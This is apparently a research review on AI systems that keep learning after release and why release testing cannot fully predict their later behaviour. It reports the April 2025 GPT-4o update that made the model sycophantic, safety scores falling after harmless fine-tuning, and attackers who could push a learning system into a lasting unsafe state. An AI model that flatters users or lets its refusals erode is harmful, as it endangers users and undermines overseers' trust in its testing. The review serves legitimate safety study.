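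Miconi, Rawal and colleagues (2020), in *Backpropamine*, let a network generate its own third factor. Each connection has a fixed weight *w*<sub>ij</sub> and a plastic part *H*<sub>ij</sub>, and the weight in use at time *t* is

*w*<sub>ij</sub> + *α*<sub>ij</sub> *H*<sub>ij</sub>(*t*).

The plastic part and its eligibility trace change as follows:

*H*<sub>ij</sub>(*t* + 1) = clip[*H*<sub>ij</sub>(*t*) + *M*(*t*) *E*<sub>ij</sub>(*t*)]

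*E*<sub>ij</sub>(*t* + 1) = (1 − *η*) *E*<sub>ij</sub>(*t*) + *η* *x*<sub>j</sub>(*t* − 1) *x*<sub>i</sub>(*t*).

The lower equation keeps most of the old trace and adds a little of the latest joint activity. The upper equation adds the trace to the plastic part in proportion to *M*(*t*), which can be positive or negative, like a rise or fall in dopamine. The "clip" step keeps *H*<sub>ij</sub> between −1 and 1, so a connection with a fixed weight of 0.5 and an *α*<sub>ij</sub> of 0.2 always stays between 0.3 and 0.7. Few biological limits on synaptic change are this strict, although many small changes could still add up to a large change in behaviour.

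*M*(*t*) is an output of the network. In the tasks with rewards, the network receives the reward as one of its inputs, and ordinary training determines how *M*(*t*) responds to it. Training runs over many short episodes and sets *w*, *α*, *η* and the weights that produce *M*(*t*). Within an episode, only the trace and the plastic part change, and the plastic part returns to zero before the next episode.

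In one task, each episode had a new target among four random patterns. The network received two patterns at a time, had to respond according to whether the target was among them, and got a reward of 1 or −1 for its answer. Networks that controlled their own plasticity learned the task. Those with plasticity but no *M*(*t*) failed, as did those with no plasticity.

The benefit was smaller in predicting text. Miconi and colleagues measured perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely words the network is choosing between. A standard network scored 104.26, one with ungated plasticity 103.80, one with the *M*(*t*) gate 102.65, and one with both the gate and the eligibility trace 102.48. The difference between the last two was not statistically significant, so these results support the gate better than the trace. A larger network, with 24.2 million parameters, improved from 62.48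 to 61.44 with a gate but no trace.

*AutoHebb* (Levine, van Dijk and Kay, 2026) uses a separate small network to produce the third factor. After each answer, this control network receives the main network's activity and a signal that the answer was right or wrong, then outputs a number that multiplies the Hebbian changes. There is no separate eligibility trace because the feedback comes within the same trial.

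The networks had to infer a ranking of eight items. Each network learned the order of neighbouring pairs (A ranks above B, B above C, and so on) and then judged pairs it had never seen, such as B and E. A version with two third factors got 98.6% right, and one with a single third factor got 90.4%. The best network with Hebbian plasticity but no third factor got 87.8%, so the third factor helped but was hardly essential.

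Gating mattered more when the networks had to learn two tasks in a row, with no cue that the task had changed. After learning a ranking and then a way of grouping items, the version with two third factors got 88% right on the ranking and 77% on the grouping. The ungated network that did best on the ranking got 72% and 52%, where guessing would give 50%. But the version with a single third factor did only about as well as the ungated networks, which suggests that a gate helps only if it can carry the right information.

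Although the networks had not been trained on this situation, when the experimenters showed the same pair repeatedly, the networks gradually lowered their own learning signal and retained their knowledge of the other pairs. A reward prediction error would have a similar effect.

A learned gate makes the update rule harder to know, because the developer writes the formula but training determines when *M*(*t*) rises and falls. Levine and colleagues cut their network down to the smallest version that could still do the ranking task, and found that it stored one number for each item and compared two items by subtraction. Nobody could expect an explanation this simple for a network with billions of weights.

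### Writing to the weights while reading

Test-time training changes some of a model's weights as it processes text. In machine learning, "test time" means when a model is in use, not when it is being tested for safety. *Select-TTT* (2026) describes a model that alternates between adjusting a small set of "fast weights" to reduce an error it can calculate from the text itself and using the adjusted weights to process the next piece of text. The fast weights act as a memory, so the model can use information that no longer fits in its context window.

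The usual learning signal is the error in predicting the next token (a word or part of a word). The next token in the text is the right answer, so the model needs no reward or human feedback. Feed-forward blocks hold much of a model's knowledge, and one prominent version, TTT-E2E, updates those in the last quarter of the layers. Training also includes such updates, so that the weights start at values from which they adapt well.

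The method requires a lot of computing resources at scale. *Select-TTT* notes that many versions need special layers and extensive training from scratch, and that updating after every token prevents the hardware from processing many tokens in parallel. *Test-Time Training with Next-Token Prediction* (2026) reduces the resources needed by putting a small fast weight inside selected blocks and updating it using states that the model already computes as it processes text.

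The July 2026 survey *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* counts 87 papers on updating weights during use and describes the field as growing fast. Some methods turn a model's reasoning into lasting memories, and others add a "sleep" phase that moves information from the context into the weights. *Continual Learning in Transition* (2026) describes TTRL, a method that uses reward at test time. Using reward makes TTRL closer to the three-factor rule, but the reward comes from the model's own sampled answers rather than the outside world.

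A model that trains on its own output can deteriorate. Luo, Li and Ghanem (2026), in *Self-Generated Feedback Destabilizes Test-Time Training*, gave TTT-E2E models the opening of a book and had them continue it for about 107,500 tokens, updating their weights as they wrote. They compared these models with identical ones that read their own text but discarded the updates. By the end, the updates had made the models worse at predicting real passages from the same book. The smallest model's loss was 3.01 nats higher than that of its comparison model, so it typically gave the correct next token about a twentieth of the probability that the comparison model did. For the largest model, with 3 billion parameters, the loss was 0.40 nats higher, which corresponds to a probability about a third lower.

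The researchers then had a frozen copy write the text while a separate model learned from it, which removed more than 98% of the damage in the two smaller models. Most of the damage therefore came from letting each update influence the text used for the next one, and generated text did little harm by itself. The size of the weight changes was a poor guide to the damage, because the models that learned from a frozen copy's text moved further from their starting weights than the models that deteriorated.

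Outside material helped if it arrived often enough. Replacing 33 of the 105 generated chunks with real text, spaced evenly, left only about 6% of the damage. Grouping the same 33 chunks into a few bursts left about 60%.

Luo and colleagues propose a remedy, Settlement, that tests an update on separate real text before making it permanent. The update under test roughly resembles an eligibility trace before its third factor arrives. Settlement nearly eliminated the damage in both models they tested. But the test measures how well the model predicts text, so an update could pass it and still make the model less likely to refuse a dangerous request.

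### Surprise and different speeds of learning

Behrouz and colleagues treat a model as a set of learning processes that run at different speeds. Their basic update is

*W*<sub>t+1</sub> = *W*<sub>t</sub> − *η* *u*<sub>t+1</sub> *x*<sub>t+1</sub><sup>T</sup>,

where *W* is a table of weights, *x* is the input, and *u* measures how the output would have to change to reduce the error. They call *u* a surprise signal. Suppose a model gave the correct next word a probability of 0.2. In the usual measure of error, the push towards that word is 1 − 0.2 = 0.8. If the model had given it 0.95, the push would be only 0.05, so a predictable word changes the weights much less than a surprising one.

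This resembles the theories in which surprise acts as a third factor, but here each output has its own surprise value instead of sharing a broadcast signal. The sign of that value determines which way the output changes. The closest counterpart to a gate is in the full system, Hope, which calculates from the current input how fast its memory should learn and how much of the old content it should keep. Reward plays no direct part in either calculation.

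Hope also contains a chain of blocks that update at different intervals. One might change every ten tokens and another every thousand. If the fast block overwrites something, the slow one may still have it. Behrouz and colleagues compare these speeds with the frequencies of brain waves, but the division of labour between the hippocampus and the cortex seems a closer parallel. How long a change lasts depends on the version. In one, the faster blocks return to learned starting values when their stretch of context ends. Other versions set the starting values differently.

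To test the idea on existing models, the researchers converted Llama 3 models with about 3 and 8 billion parameters and trained them on a further 15 billion tokens. The converted models then learned to sort text into categories that arrived over time, such as different kinds of banking query. They outperformed both elastic weight consolidation and the ordinary models learning from examples in their context. In separate tests of recall from long texts, Hope found a single hidden passkey in a 16,000-token text every time, compared with 79.8% for a standard transformer, the design behind most language models. But when the text contained several similar facts with different labels, Hope found the right one 14.8% of the time, compared with 61.4% for the transformer.

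Lasting changes are easier to make if the learning happens offline. Ryan, Devine and colleagues (2026), in *Microfitting*, trained a small module for each of a company's documents and loaded it whenever someone asked about that document. The main model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, has 284 billion parameters and stays frozen. Each module adds 12.7 million parameters, about 0.004% of that total. Accuracy on questions about business documents rose by 38.2% relative to the model without modules. The modules last until someone replaces or deletes them, and a new one can't overwrite an old one. The system also revises how it writes practice questions, but adopts a revision only if it improves results on new documents and questions.

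| Design | What changes | What controls the change | How long it lasts | Largest scale shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spiking models cited by Gerstner and colleagues | Synaptic weights | Reward minus expected reward | Until a later change | Simulated circuits |
| Miconi and colleagues | A plastic part of each connection | A signal the network learns to produce | One episode | 24.2 million parameters |
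| Levine and colleagues | Plastic weights in chosen layers | One or two learned signals, based on activity and feedback | One episode | Small networks that rank or group items |
| TTT-E2E, as tested by Luo and colleagues | Feed-forward weights in the later layers | Error in predicting the next token | The current stream of text | 3 billion parameters |
| Behrouz and colleagues | Blocks that update at different speeds | Prediction error and learned rates | Depends on the block and version | About 8 billion parameters |
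| Ryan and colleagues | A separate module for each document | Scheduled training on practice questions | Until replaced or deleted | Modules for a frozen model of 284 billion parameters |

Of these designs, the ones most like the three-factor rule are the smallest, and the two artificial networks with a learned third factor lose their changes after every episode. The largest model's changes last the longest, but they come from scheduled training with no dopamine-like signal. This pattern may reflect what engineers have tried so far more than any limit on what would work. For now, a system that learns extensively in use is more likely to learn by reducing prediction errors or storing text than by using a dopamine-like signal.

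### Learning with fixed weights

A network can also learn without changing its weights. Jane Wang and colleagues proposed in 2018 that the prefrontal cortex, a region at the front of the brain involved in planning, works partly this way. As Miconi and colleagues describe the model, a reward prediction error like the one attributed to dopamine slowly trains a recurrent network, whose activity at one moment affects its activity at the next. After training on many related tasks, the network can learn a new one through changes in its activity alone.

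An invented example shows how this is possible. In each new game, one of two levers pays out. A network with fixed weights keeps a count that starts at zero. The count goes up by 1 after a paid press on the left or an unpaid press on the right, and down by 1 after the opposite results. The network presses left if the count is positive, right if it is negative, and at random if it is zero.

Suppose the network first presses the left lever and gets no reward. The count falls to −1, so the network switches to the right lever. Four rewarded presses there take the count to −5. If the reward then moves to the left lever, the network needs five unrewarded presses to bring the count back to zero. It has learned which lever is rewarded, become slower to switch, and started to unlearn, all with the same weights. The slow, dopamine-like training would find the weights that produce such a count.

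On this account, dopamine might matter greatly for an animal's ability to learn a task even if it doesn't change the relevant synapses on each trial. But the fact that a model can learn this way doesn't prove that the prefrontal cortex does, and neural activity seems poorly suited to storing a memory for weeks. The rats that learned new flavour-place pairs in about one session, for instance, had to remember them after a rest. Quick learning through activity and slower storage in synapses could easily work together.

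A language model with fixed weights learns within a conversation in a comparable way, since its earlier text affects its later answers. In some designs, this temporary memory even follows a Hebbian rule. Behrouz and colleagues discuss linear attention, in which the model stores each piece of information as a "value" under a "key" by adding their product to a table:

*M*<sub>t</sub> = *M*<sub>t−1</sub> + *v*<sub>t</sub> *k*<sub>t</sub><sup>T</sup>.

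If the table starts at (0, 0), the key is (1, 0) and the value is 5, the table becomes (5, 0). Looking up the key (1, 0) now returns 5, and looking up (0, 1) returns 0. If the same pair comes again, the table becomes (10, 0) and looking up (1, 0) returns 10. Simple Hebbian learning produces the same kind of runaway growth. Other models use the delta rule, which adds only the difference between the new value and what the table already returns for that key. When the pair repeats, that difference is 5 − 5 = 0, so the table doesn't change, just as a fully expected reward produces no prediction error.

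We could describe this table as either the model's activity or a set of fast weights. The mathematics is the same either way, so Behrouz and colleagues count test-time training as a form of learning from context. They add that the model loses what it learns this way once the context is gone.

For someone relying on a test at release, whether anything carries over between sessions therefore matters more than whether the weights change. If a network resets after each session, the next user starts with the system the testers had, even if the weights changed during the session. But a model with fixed weights can start a session in an untested state if it keeps permanent notes from earlier ones.

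## Why good behaviour at release does not determine later behaviour

A test at release measures only how a learning system behaves at the start. Its later behaviour also depends on how it learns and what it encounters. Two systems can give identical answers to every question a tester asks and then respond very differently to the same experience.

### State, output and update rule

In Pacchiardi and colleagues' notation, a learning system's answers depend on its internal state *z* as well as the input *x*. After each turn *t*, the update rule, which we can call *U*, combines the state, the input, the output *y* and any feedback *r* to produce the next state:

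*z*<sub>t+1</sub> = *U*(*z*<sub>t</sub>, *x*<sub>t</sub>, *y*<sub>t</sub>, *r*<sub>t</sub>).

A black-box test, which uses only inputs and outputs, samples answers at the first state, *z*<sub>0</sub>. Even that state is visible only through its effect on the answers.

The full state of a large model is too big to be much use in a test report and is hard to compare between systems. Pacchiardi and colleagues therefore summarise it as a behavioural profile, which covers what the system can do and what it tends to do, such as how often it refuses a request. They compare this to how psychologists describe people by their traits instead of their genes and life history. But two systems with the same profile can have different states, and the update rule acts on the state.

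### Two networks with the same answers

The problem already appears in a network with two weights. Suppose the network multiplies its input by *w*<sub>1</sub> and then multiplies the result by *w*<sub>2</sub>:

output = *w*<sub>2</sub> × *w*<sub>1</sub> × input.

In a "balanced" network, both weights are 1. In a "lopsided" one, *w*<sub>1</sub> is 10 and *w*<sub>2</sub> is 0.1. Both networks return every input unchanged, so no black-box test of any length can distinguish them.

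Both networks now learn from one example, with an input of 1 and a correct output of 1.2. They are trained to reduce half the squared error, ½(output − 1.2)<sup>2</sup>. Each network's output is 0.2 too low. Gradient descent, the standard training method, changes each weight in proportion to the error, the input and the other weight. The other weight matters because it determines how much a change affects the output. With a learning rate of 0.1, *w*<sub>1</sub> rises by 0.02 × *w*<sub>2</sub>, and *w*<sub>2</sub> rises by 0.02 × *w*<sub>1</sub>.

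| Network | Weights at release | Output at release | Weights after one step | Output after one step | Output after two steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced | 1 and 1 | 1 | 1.02 and 1.02 | 1.04 | 1.07 |
| Lopsided | 10 and 0.1 | 1 | 10.002 and 0.3 | 3.00 | −14.9 |

The balanced network moves a fifth of the way to the correct answer. The lopsided network overshoots to 3.00, and repeating the example makes its error much worse. The damage also spreads to other inputs. After one step, an input of 5 produces 5.2 in the balanced network and 15.0 in the lopsided one.

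Multiplying out the new weights shows where the difference comes from. The output after one step is

1 + 0.02 × (*w*<sub>1</sub><sup>2</sup> + *w*<sub>2</sub><sup>2</sup>) + 0.0004.

A test at release reveals only the product of the weights, which is 1 in both networks. The effect of the update depends on the sum of their squares, which is 2 in the balanced network and 100.01 in the lopsided one.

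At a learning rate of 0.01, the lopsided network learns faster than the balanced one. After one step, it lands almost exactly on the target of 1.2, while the balanced network reaches only 1.004. A developer can't make every network safe by choosing a low enough rate. At 0.001, the lopsided network moves only to 1.02, but a network with weights of 100 and 0.01 passes the same release test and then jumps to 3.00. For any learning rate above zero, some network with perfect answers at release will go badly wrong after one step.

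### What testing can guarantee

The same kind of rescaling is possible inside much larger networks. Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues (*Hair-Trigger Alignment*, 2026) prove that, under mild conditions, no amount of black-box testing can guarantee that a network that now avoids a given set of forbidden answers will still avoid them after a single training step, even on harmless data.

This result shows what could happen but does not measure how often it does. Bakman and colleagues also gave ordinary models one training step on 32 harmless examples. They then tested the models on AdvBench, a set of 500 harmful instructions, and had another model judge whether each response was safe. The safety score of Llama-3.2-3B, a small language model from Meta, fell from 0.975 to 0.973, a difference of one response in 500. The researchers do not claim that the extreme case commonly arises in normal training,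 though they think milder versions might, for example after several harmless updates.

Mistral-7B, another ordinary model, changed more. Its AdvBench score fell from 0.852 to 0.809 after a step on the same harmless examples. When the step used school maths problems instead, the score fell to 0.786, equivalent to 33 more unsafe responses in 500. With a step ten times larger, Mistral-7B broke down, while Llama-3.2-3B kept its safety score. This shows that one model's tolerance for an update doesn't reliably predict another's, though it isn't a real-life version of the two networks above, because these models already differed before the update.

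Ordinary training may avoid the most lopsided networks, for two reasons. Developers often add a penalty on the squares of the weights, which favours weights of 1 and 1 over 10 and 0.1. Gradient descent also doesn't create the imbalance by itself in the two-weight example, because each small step slightly shrinks the difference between the two squared weights. Neither argument necessarily holds for a network with billions of weights. Still, a developer who has updated many similar models without trouble has some evidence that the next update will go well, though no test of the model's answers can guarantee it.

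Computer scientists discovered related limits in the 1950s using automata, simple machines in which each input produces an output and may change the internal state. *Inexhaustible uncertainty* describes Edward Moore's 1956 proof that there is an automaton whose starting state no experiment can determine, even though for any two of its states, some experiment can tell them apart. Experimenting changes the machine's state, so a test that separates state A from state B may destroy the evidence needed to separate A from C. AI testers can avoid this by restoring a snapshot of the system before each question, which nobody can do with an animal.

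A snapshot of a system doesn't remove the limits on what tests can reveal. According to Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Automata, experiments with*, no algorithm can identify every automaton from its responses if the number of states is unknown, though many automata can be identified this way. A machine that has behaved normally for a thousand inputs could contain a counter that changes its behaviour at the next one. A known limit on the number of states would also limit how long such a change could stay hidden. Even a little information about a system's internals can therefore make tests of its responses more informative.

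### The same rhythm from different nerve circuits

Nerve circuits can also produce the same output with different internal settings. The best-studied example is a small group of cells that drives rhythmic stomach movements in crabs and lobsters. Prinz, Bucher and Marder (2004) simulated this circuit with three model cells and seven synapses. They tried 150 combinations of cells and gave each synapse five or six possible strengths, ranging from no connection to one strong enough to dominate the receiving cell, which produced 20,250,000 circuits.

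The researchers compared the results with recordings from 99 lobsters. In 452,516 of the circuits, or 2.2%, all 15 measured features of the rhythm fell within the animals' range. Among these circuits, six of the seven synapses varied over the whole tested range. Most synapses still varied that widely within groups of circuits whose rhythms differed by less than 10% on every feature.

A model can show that such variety is possible without showing that it occurs in animals. Nowotny and Rabinovich questioned whether a database of models could settle the matter in their reply, *Models Wagging the Dog*. Later measurements support a narrower version of the claim. Marder (2023), in *Individual Variability, Statistics, and the Resilience of Nervous Systems*, reports that individual properties of these circuits typically vary two- to sixfold between animals. That is much less than the hundredfold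 range in the simulations, but enough to matter when conditions change.

Rinberg, Taylor and Marder (2013), in *The Effects of Temperature on the Stability of a Neuronal Oscillator*, isolated the pacemaker cells of 14 crabs and heated them from 11°C to 31°C. The pacemakers' speeds did not become more varied up to 19°C, but they diverged at higher temperatures. Three kept speeding up all the way to 31°C, four levelled off or slowed down, and seven stopped. In the researchers' models, pacemakers that behaved almost identically at 11°C also diverged when hot, and their exact settings at 11°C determined how they failed.

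The pacemakers that had stopped recovered when they cooled, so heating a circuit is more like giving an AI system an unfamiliar kind of input than teaching it something. *Rhythmic circuit function is more robust to changes in synaptic than intrinsic conductances* offers a closer comparison to an update, because the researchers changed the circuit's internal settings directly. They built 100 model circuits with similar rhythms, then altered their settings at random. Some circuits kept their rhythm under much larger changes than others did. All of them withstood changes to their synapses better than changes to the electrical properties of their cells, so the effect of an update also depends on which settings it changes.

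Past experience can leave differences that do not show under normal conditions. Marder reports that circuits from crabs caught in 2006 and 2016 had lost all activity by 31°C, while those from 2012 and 2021 still had a strong rhythm. The sea had been warmer in 2012 and 2021, and weeks in warm laboratory tanks produced a smaller effect in the same direction. All the animals looked normal at 11°C, the usual test temperature. Like the eligibility traces that a test pulse misses, these hidden differences affected what happened later, but they lasted far longer.

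*Persistent adaptation through dual-timescale regulation of ion channel properties* (Mondal, Calabrese and Marder, 2026) offers one explanation, based on a model in which 20 simulated nerve cells were exposed to high potassium three times, for half an hour each time. In 19 of them, normal bursts of firing took much longer to return during the first exposure than during later ones. Most cells fired normally again between exposures, so their ordinary activity gave little sign of this adaptation. What had changed was the number of ion channels, the pores that carry electric current into and out of the cell. This number changed slowly and still reflected the first exposure afterwards.

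Alonso, Rue and Marder (2023), in *Gating of homeostatic regulation of intrinsic excitability produces cryptic long-term storage*, show how regulation can allow differences in ion channels to persist behind similar activity. Their model cell adjusts its channels until its activity is close to a target and then stops. Different starting points lead to similar activity with different numbers of channels, and nothing pushes the cell towards one particular set. Similarly, when an AI system is trained only on its outputs, many sets of weights can earn the same score.

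### Small differences that grow

Even someone who could see inside a system might struggle to predict it far ahead. Pacchiardi and colleagues note that forecasting assumes that small differences in a system's state or inputs lead to small differences in its later behaviour. In a chaotic system, such as the weather, this assumption fails. A small difference *d*<sub>0</sub> initially grows as

*d*(*t*) = *d*<sub>0</sub> e<sup>*λt*</sup>,

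where *λ*, known as the Lyapunov exponent, sets the speed of growth. Suppose *λ* is 0.1 per session and a difference of 0.1 in behaviour would matter. If we know the starting state to within one part in a million, a forecast lasts about 115 sessions. Measuring the state ten times more precisely adds only 23.

Pacchiardi and colleagues consider such behaviour plausible in AI systems that learn in use, but do not demonstrate it. Randomness in the system wouldn't necessarily prevent it. The nearest evidence comes from ordinary training, where tiny differences can grow. In *Nondeterminism and Instability in Neural Network Optimization*, Summers and Dinneen (2021) trained two networks to sort small pictures into ten categories. Everything was identical except one weight, which differed by the smallest amount the computer could store. The networks' accuracy differed by 0.18 percentage points after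 one pass through the training pictures and by 10.42 after three, but by the end of training one scored 90.0% and the other 90.12%.

The networks still differed despite their nearly equal final scores. When Summers and Dinneen trained many copies with various random differences, pairs of copies gave different answers for more than 10% of the pictures, although their overall accuracy hardly varied. Changing a single bit caused about as much variation as the other differences did. A tester who saw only the overall score would miss these differences.

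Networks are usually much less sensitive to small changes in their weights once they have had some training. Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025), in *The Butterfly Effect*, made two copies of a network, altered one slightly, and gave both exactly the same training from then on. Altering a single weight at the start reliably led the copies to different solutions. The same small changes had much less effect when made 0.5% of the way through training. Networks that had already been trained on another task were often orders of magnitude more stable than new ones.

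This is encouraging, since a system has already had a lot of training by the time it is released. But for some language tasks, the model version with the longest initial training was the least stable when it learned the new task. Kwok and colleagues also found that differences between copies did not grow exponentially, so their results support the claim of sensitivity but do not confirm the comparison with chaos.

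They altered each network only once, but copies of a system in use would keep having different experiences. Summers and Dinneen's method is closer to that situation, because their random differences continued throughout training. The final networks varied almost as much when these differences began only after the first 50 of 500 passes. Neither experiment measured refusals or other safety behaviour, and both used fixed training data. The experiments show that a small difference can matter, but not how quickly an assistant's behaviour would become unpredictable.

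### More than one stable outcome

A learning system may also have several possible end states, even if it isn't especially sensitive to small differences. An attractor is a state that the system moves towards from a range of starting points, called its basin. Pacchiardi and colleagues give the example of a Hopfield network, which stores several patterns as attractors. If the network's activity starts close to one pattern, it settles into that pattern, and an observer learns nothing about the others.

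An imaginary assistant shows why this matters for testing. Suppose when it grants fewer than 40% of risky requests, it attracts mostly cautious users, whose feedback makes it grant even fewer. Above 40%, it attracts users who push the figure higher. It grants 5% at release, so in ordinary use the figure always falls towards zero, and a thousand trial runs could all end there. But an unusual group of users, or an attacker, might push the figure past 40%, and it would then keep rising even if they left.

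This kind of self-reinforcement could occur in AI systems that store past work. *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents* (2025) describes agents that retrieve records of earlier tasks as examples for new ones. A mistake in a record can cause a mistake in the next task, which the agent then stores as another example. The agents consistently performed worse than when the researchers supplied error-free records. *More Memory, Worse Agents* (2026) adds that an error can enter a general lesson the agent draws from its experience, and that this lesson can then influence the experience behind later lessons. It also notes that errors needn't grow at every round. These findings show how a bad state could sustain itself, but they don't show that the agents had two distinct end states.

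Nearly identical mice split into persistent and non-persistent groups when shocks accompanied a reward, but that split could reflect differences that existed before the shocks. Some learning processes seem to have a single end state. In *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution* (2026), researchers repeatedly retrained a language model on its own text. The runs became more alike, with a measure of the difference between them falling from 0.042 to 0.019 over ten rounds. The researchers estimated that the process would be 95% complete by round 17.

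But a shared outcome isn't necessarily a good one. The text became more regular and used a narrower range of constructions. The experiment also measured features of language rather than refusals, which could have followed a different pattern. Testers have to establish whether a system has one end state or several for the behaviour that matters, under the kind of learning the system will do.

### What a clean sample can rule out

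A tester can show that a system is sensitive to its starting conditions with two runs that start almost identically and diverge, and can reveal another end state with one run that settles there. Ruling out both problems is much harder, because it requires a claim about every state the system could reach. Pacchiardi and colleagues point out that even if every trial run ends well, the system may still have a rare route to bad behaviour.

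The trial runs still provide evidence. If 1,000 independent runs resemble real use and all end well, a tester can be 95% confident that fewer than about 0.3% of similar runs would go wrong over the same period, since 0.997<sup>1000</sup> is about 0.05. That may be enough for a system with few users, but if a million copies learn separately, up to about 3,000 could still fail. The runs also provide little evidence about longer periods of use.

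The calculation doesn't apply to an attacker, who has no reason to behave like a typical user. If one sequence of messages in a billion leads to a dangerous state, random trials will almost certainly miss it, but someone searching for it may find it. Pacchiardi and colleagues warn that the resulting behaviour could also persist long after the attack.

### When a release test can still predict later behaviour

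We can often correctly predict what people will do from what they have done. Someone could reasonably object that the examples above rely on large updates, unusual weights or strange inputs. A test at release should still tell us a lot about later behaviour if updates are small, the update rule is known and the inputs are predictable, but each of these conditions is harder to meet than it sounds.

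Updates count as small here only if they have a small effect on behaviour, which a small change in the weights doesn't guarantee. In the two-network example, the update changed both sets of weights by 2% of their overall size, but it raised the balanced network's output by 4% and tripled the lopsided network's. Luo and colleagues also found that the size of the weight changes was a poor guide to the damage in models learning from their own text. Kwok and colleagues found that the distance between two networks' weights was closely related to how separate their solutions were in image tasks, but found little or no such relation in the language models they studied.

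Small effects can also add up. If each session can raise the share of dangerous requests that a system grants by 0.1 percentage points, 500 sessions could raise it by 50 points. The ordinary Llama model's AdvBench score fell by 0.002 after one step. A hundred falls of that size would take it from 0.975 to 0.775. Later changes could just as easily cancel out, and we can't predict which will happen from a single step.

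We therefore need a limit on the total change, or a reason why changes fade. Pacchiardi and colleagues suggest contractive update rules, which make differences between copies shrink over time. Suppose a rule also pulled the system a tenth of the way back towards its release behaviour before each new change of up to 0.1 points. The total change would then never exceed 1 point, because at that level the pull would cancel the largest possible new change. A rule this restrictive might also prevent much useful learning, a general problem with methods that enforce small updates.

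Knowing the update rule helps only if we also know the state. Someone who knew the exact learning rate and training example for the two networks, but had seen only their answers, couldn't say whether the next output would be 1.04 or 3.00. They would also need the weights and anything else the rule uses, such as the running averages of past changes that many training algorithms keep. A developer has all of this, but an outside tester with black-box access doesn't. Even a developer may not fully understand a rule that the system has partly learned, such as a network's control over its own plasticity. If small differences grow quickly, tiny errors in what is known about the state would limit how far ahead anyone could predict.

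Testers would need to know only what kinds of input the system will receive and how often, not the exact inputs, provided that most input sequences fitting that description have similar effects. This is realistic for some narrow systems. For example, a speech recogniser that adapts to its owner's voice will receive much the same voice as input tomorrow, whatever it transcribes today.

General-purpose assistants are harder to test because their outputs affect their later inputs. For example, an agent that chooses which website to open also determines what it reads next. If a coding assistant starts refusing fewer requests, people may ask it for different things. Records of how people used the tested version would then become a worse guide to the inputs the system receives as it changes. An attacker could make these records even less useful by deliberately choosing inputs that testers did not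 expect.

A developer doesn't always need to meet all three conditions. A developer who knew the system's exact state, learning rule and future inputs could simulate its later behaviour, even if the updates were large. A reliable limit on the total change in behaviour would also be enough, even if nobody could predict what users would type. For an assistant that learns separately from millions of people, limiting the change looks much more achievable than predicting the inputs.

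## How much AI systems change after release today

In late 2026, AI products store most of what they learn during use as text, in memories and notes. Their weights usually change only when the developer releases a new version. But at least one company releases new weights several times a day, trained on its customers' recent reactions.

### Stored memory and fixed weights

Pacchiardi and colleagues describe memory across sessions as already in wide use. ChatGPT can carry information from one conversation to the next, and many agents write files that they read again later. The forum post *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* gives the example of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, where several copies working on the same task can share one file of notes, so a single line in it can affect them all. Mao, Zhao and colleagues explain in *Practice Makes Unsafe* (2026) that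 Hermes, an agent from Nous Research, reviews its work in the background and saves reusable procedures called skills.

OpenAI launched its personal agents, called dots, on September 29, 2026. Its *Introducing dots* describes how they can keep working across complex projects. Such projects require an agent to keep some record of its work. On December 2, the company opened dots to subscribers who pay $20 a month (Bonifacic, 2026, *OpenAI brings its Dots personal agents to users*).

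No major developer appears to have announced a general-purpose assistant whose weights change as people use it. Pacchiardi and colleagues describe such changes as being at the research stage. In November 2026, a team led by Jiajun Fan published a method that lets a 27-billion-parameter model examine its mistakes and edit its own weights. One editing session raised its accuracy by 6.6 percentage points on 490 problems it had not seen, as Faisal reports in *An AI Model Just Rewrote Its Own Weights* (2026).

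The lack of an announcement is only moderate evidence that a model's weights haven't changed, because developers don't always disclose when they change the weights behind a product's name. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company made five major updates to GPT-4o in about a year. It admitted that it hadn't proactively announced the April 2025 update and that its release notes gave too little information. A customer who notices different behaviour usually can't tell whether the cause is new weights, a new instruction from the developer or a stored memory.

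### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The April 2025 update made GPT-4o sycophantic, meaning too eager to please. The model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI acknowledged that this could endanger people's mental health.

OpenAI trains its assistants partly by scoring their answers with several reward signals, for things such as correctness, safety and whether users like the answer. For this update, it added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. It also changed how the model used memory and newer data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

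An invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose the main signal gives a frank answer 0.8 and a flattering one 0.6, while users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings give them 0.4 and 0.9. If the ratings make up 20% of the reward, the frank answer scores higher, 0.72 to 0.66. If they make up 40%, the flattering answer scores higher, 0.72 to 0.64. Training makes the higher-scoring kind of answer more likely, so changing the proportions can reverse what the model learns. OpenAI has not published the real proportions. In its first explanation a few days earlier, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

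The results of OpenAI's tests before release were mostly good. The company ran its usual sets of questions on mathematics, coding, personality and safety, and gave the new model to a small number of users, who seemed to like it. Some expert testers said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, though they were more concerned about its tone and style. None of the tests that could have delayed the release measured sycophancy, although people at OpenAI had discussed the risk for some time. OpenAI gave the favourable results more weight than the testers' unease and released the model.

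OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day. By Sunday it could see something was wrong, and late that night it changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the harm. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. It later promised to treat behaviour and personality problems as reasons to block a release, and to add tests for sycophancy.

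GPT-4o's weights did not change in response to users during those days. OpenAI had trained a new version on feedback it already had, then tested it. The tests missed the sycophancy because they didn't measure it, so this isn't a case of an accurate result going out of date. But it is good evidence of what a model can learn from users' approval. A system that updated itself automatically could learn the same behavior without anyone having a chance to object before it reached users. OpenAI also found that users' stored memories made the sycophancy worse in some cases, though it had no evidence of a general effect.

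### Cursor's frequent releases

Cursor, a company that makes a code editor, turns customers' reactions into new weights much faster. Its Tab model suggests a programmer's next change to the code, which the programmer can accept by pressing the Tab key. The model handles more than 400 million requests a day. Cursor trains it on which suggestions people accept, as Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain explain in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*. The new model came out in September 2025, according to C# Corner's *Cursor Improves Tab Suggestions with Reinforcement Learning* (2025).

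In a simplified version of their reward, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one earns −0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If a suggestion has a probability *p* of being right for the user, showing it earns on average

0.75*p* − 0.25(1 − *p*) = *p* − 0.25.

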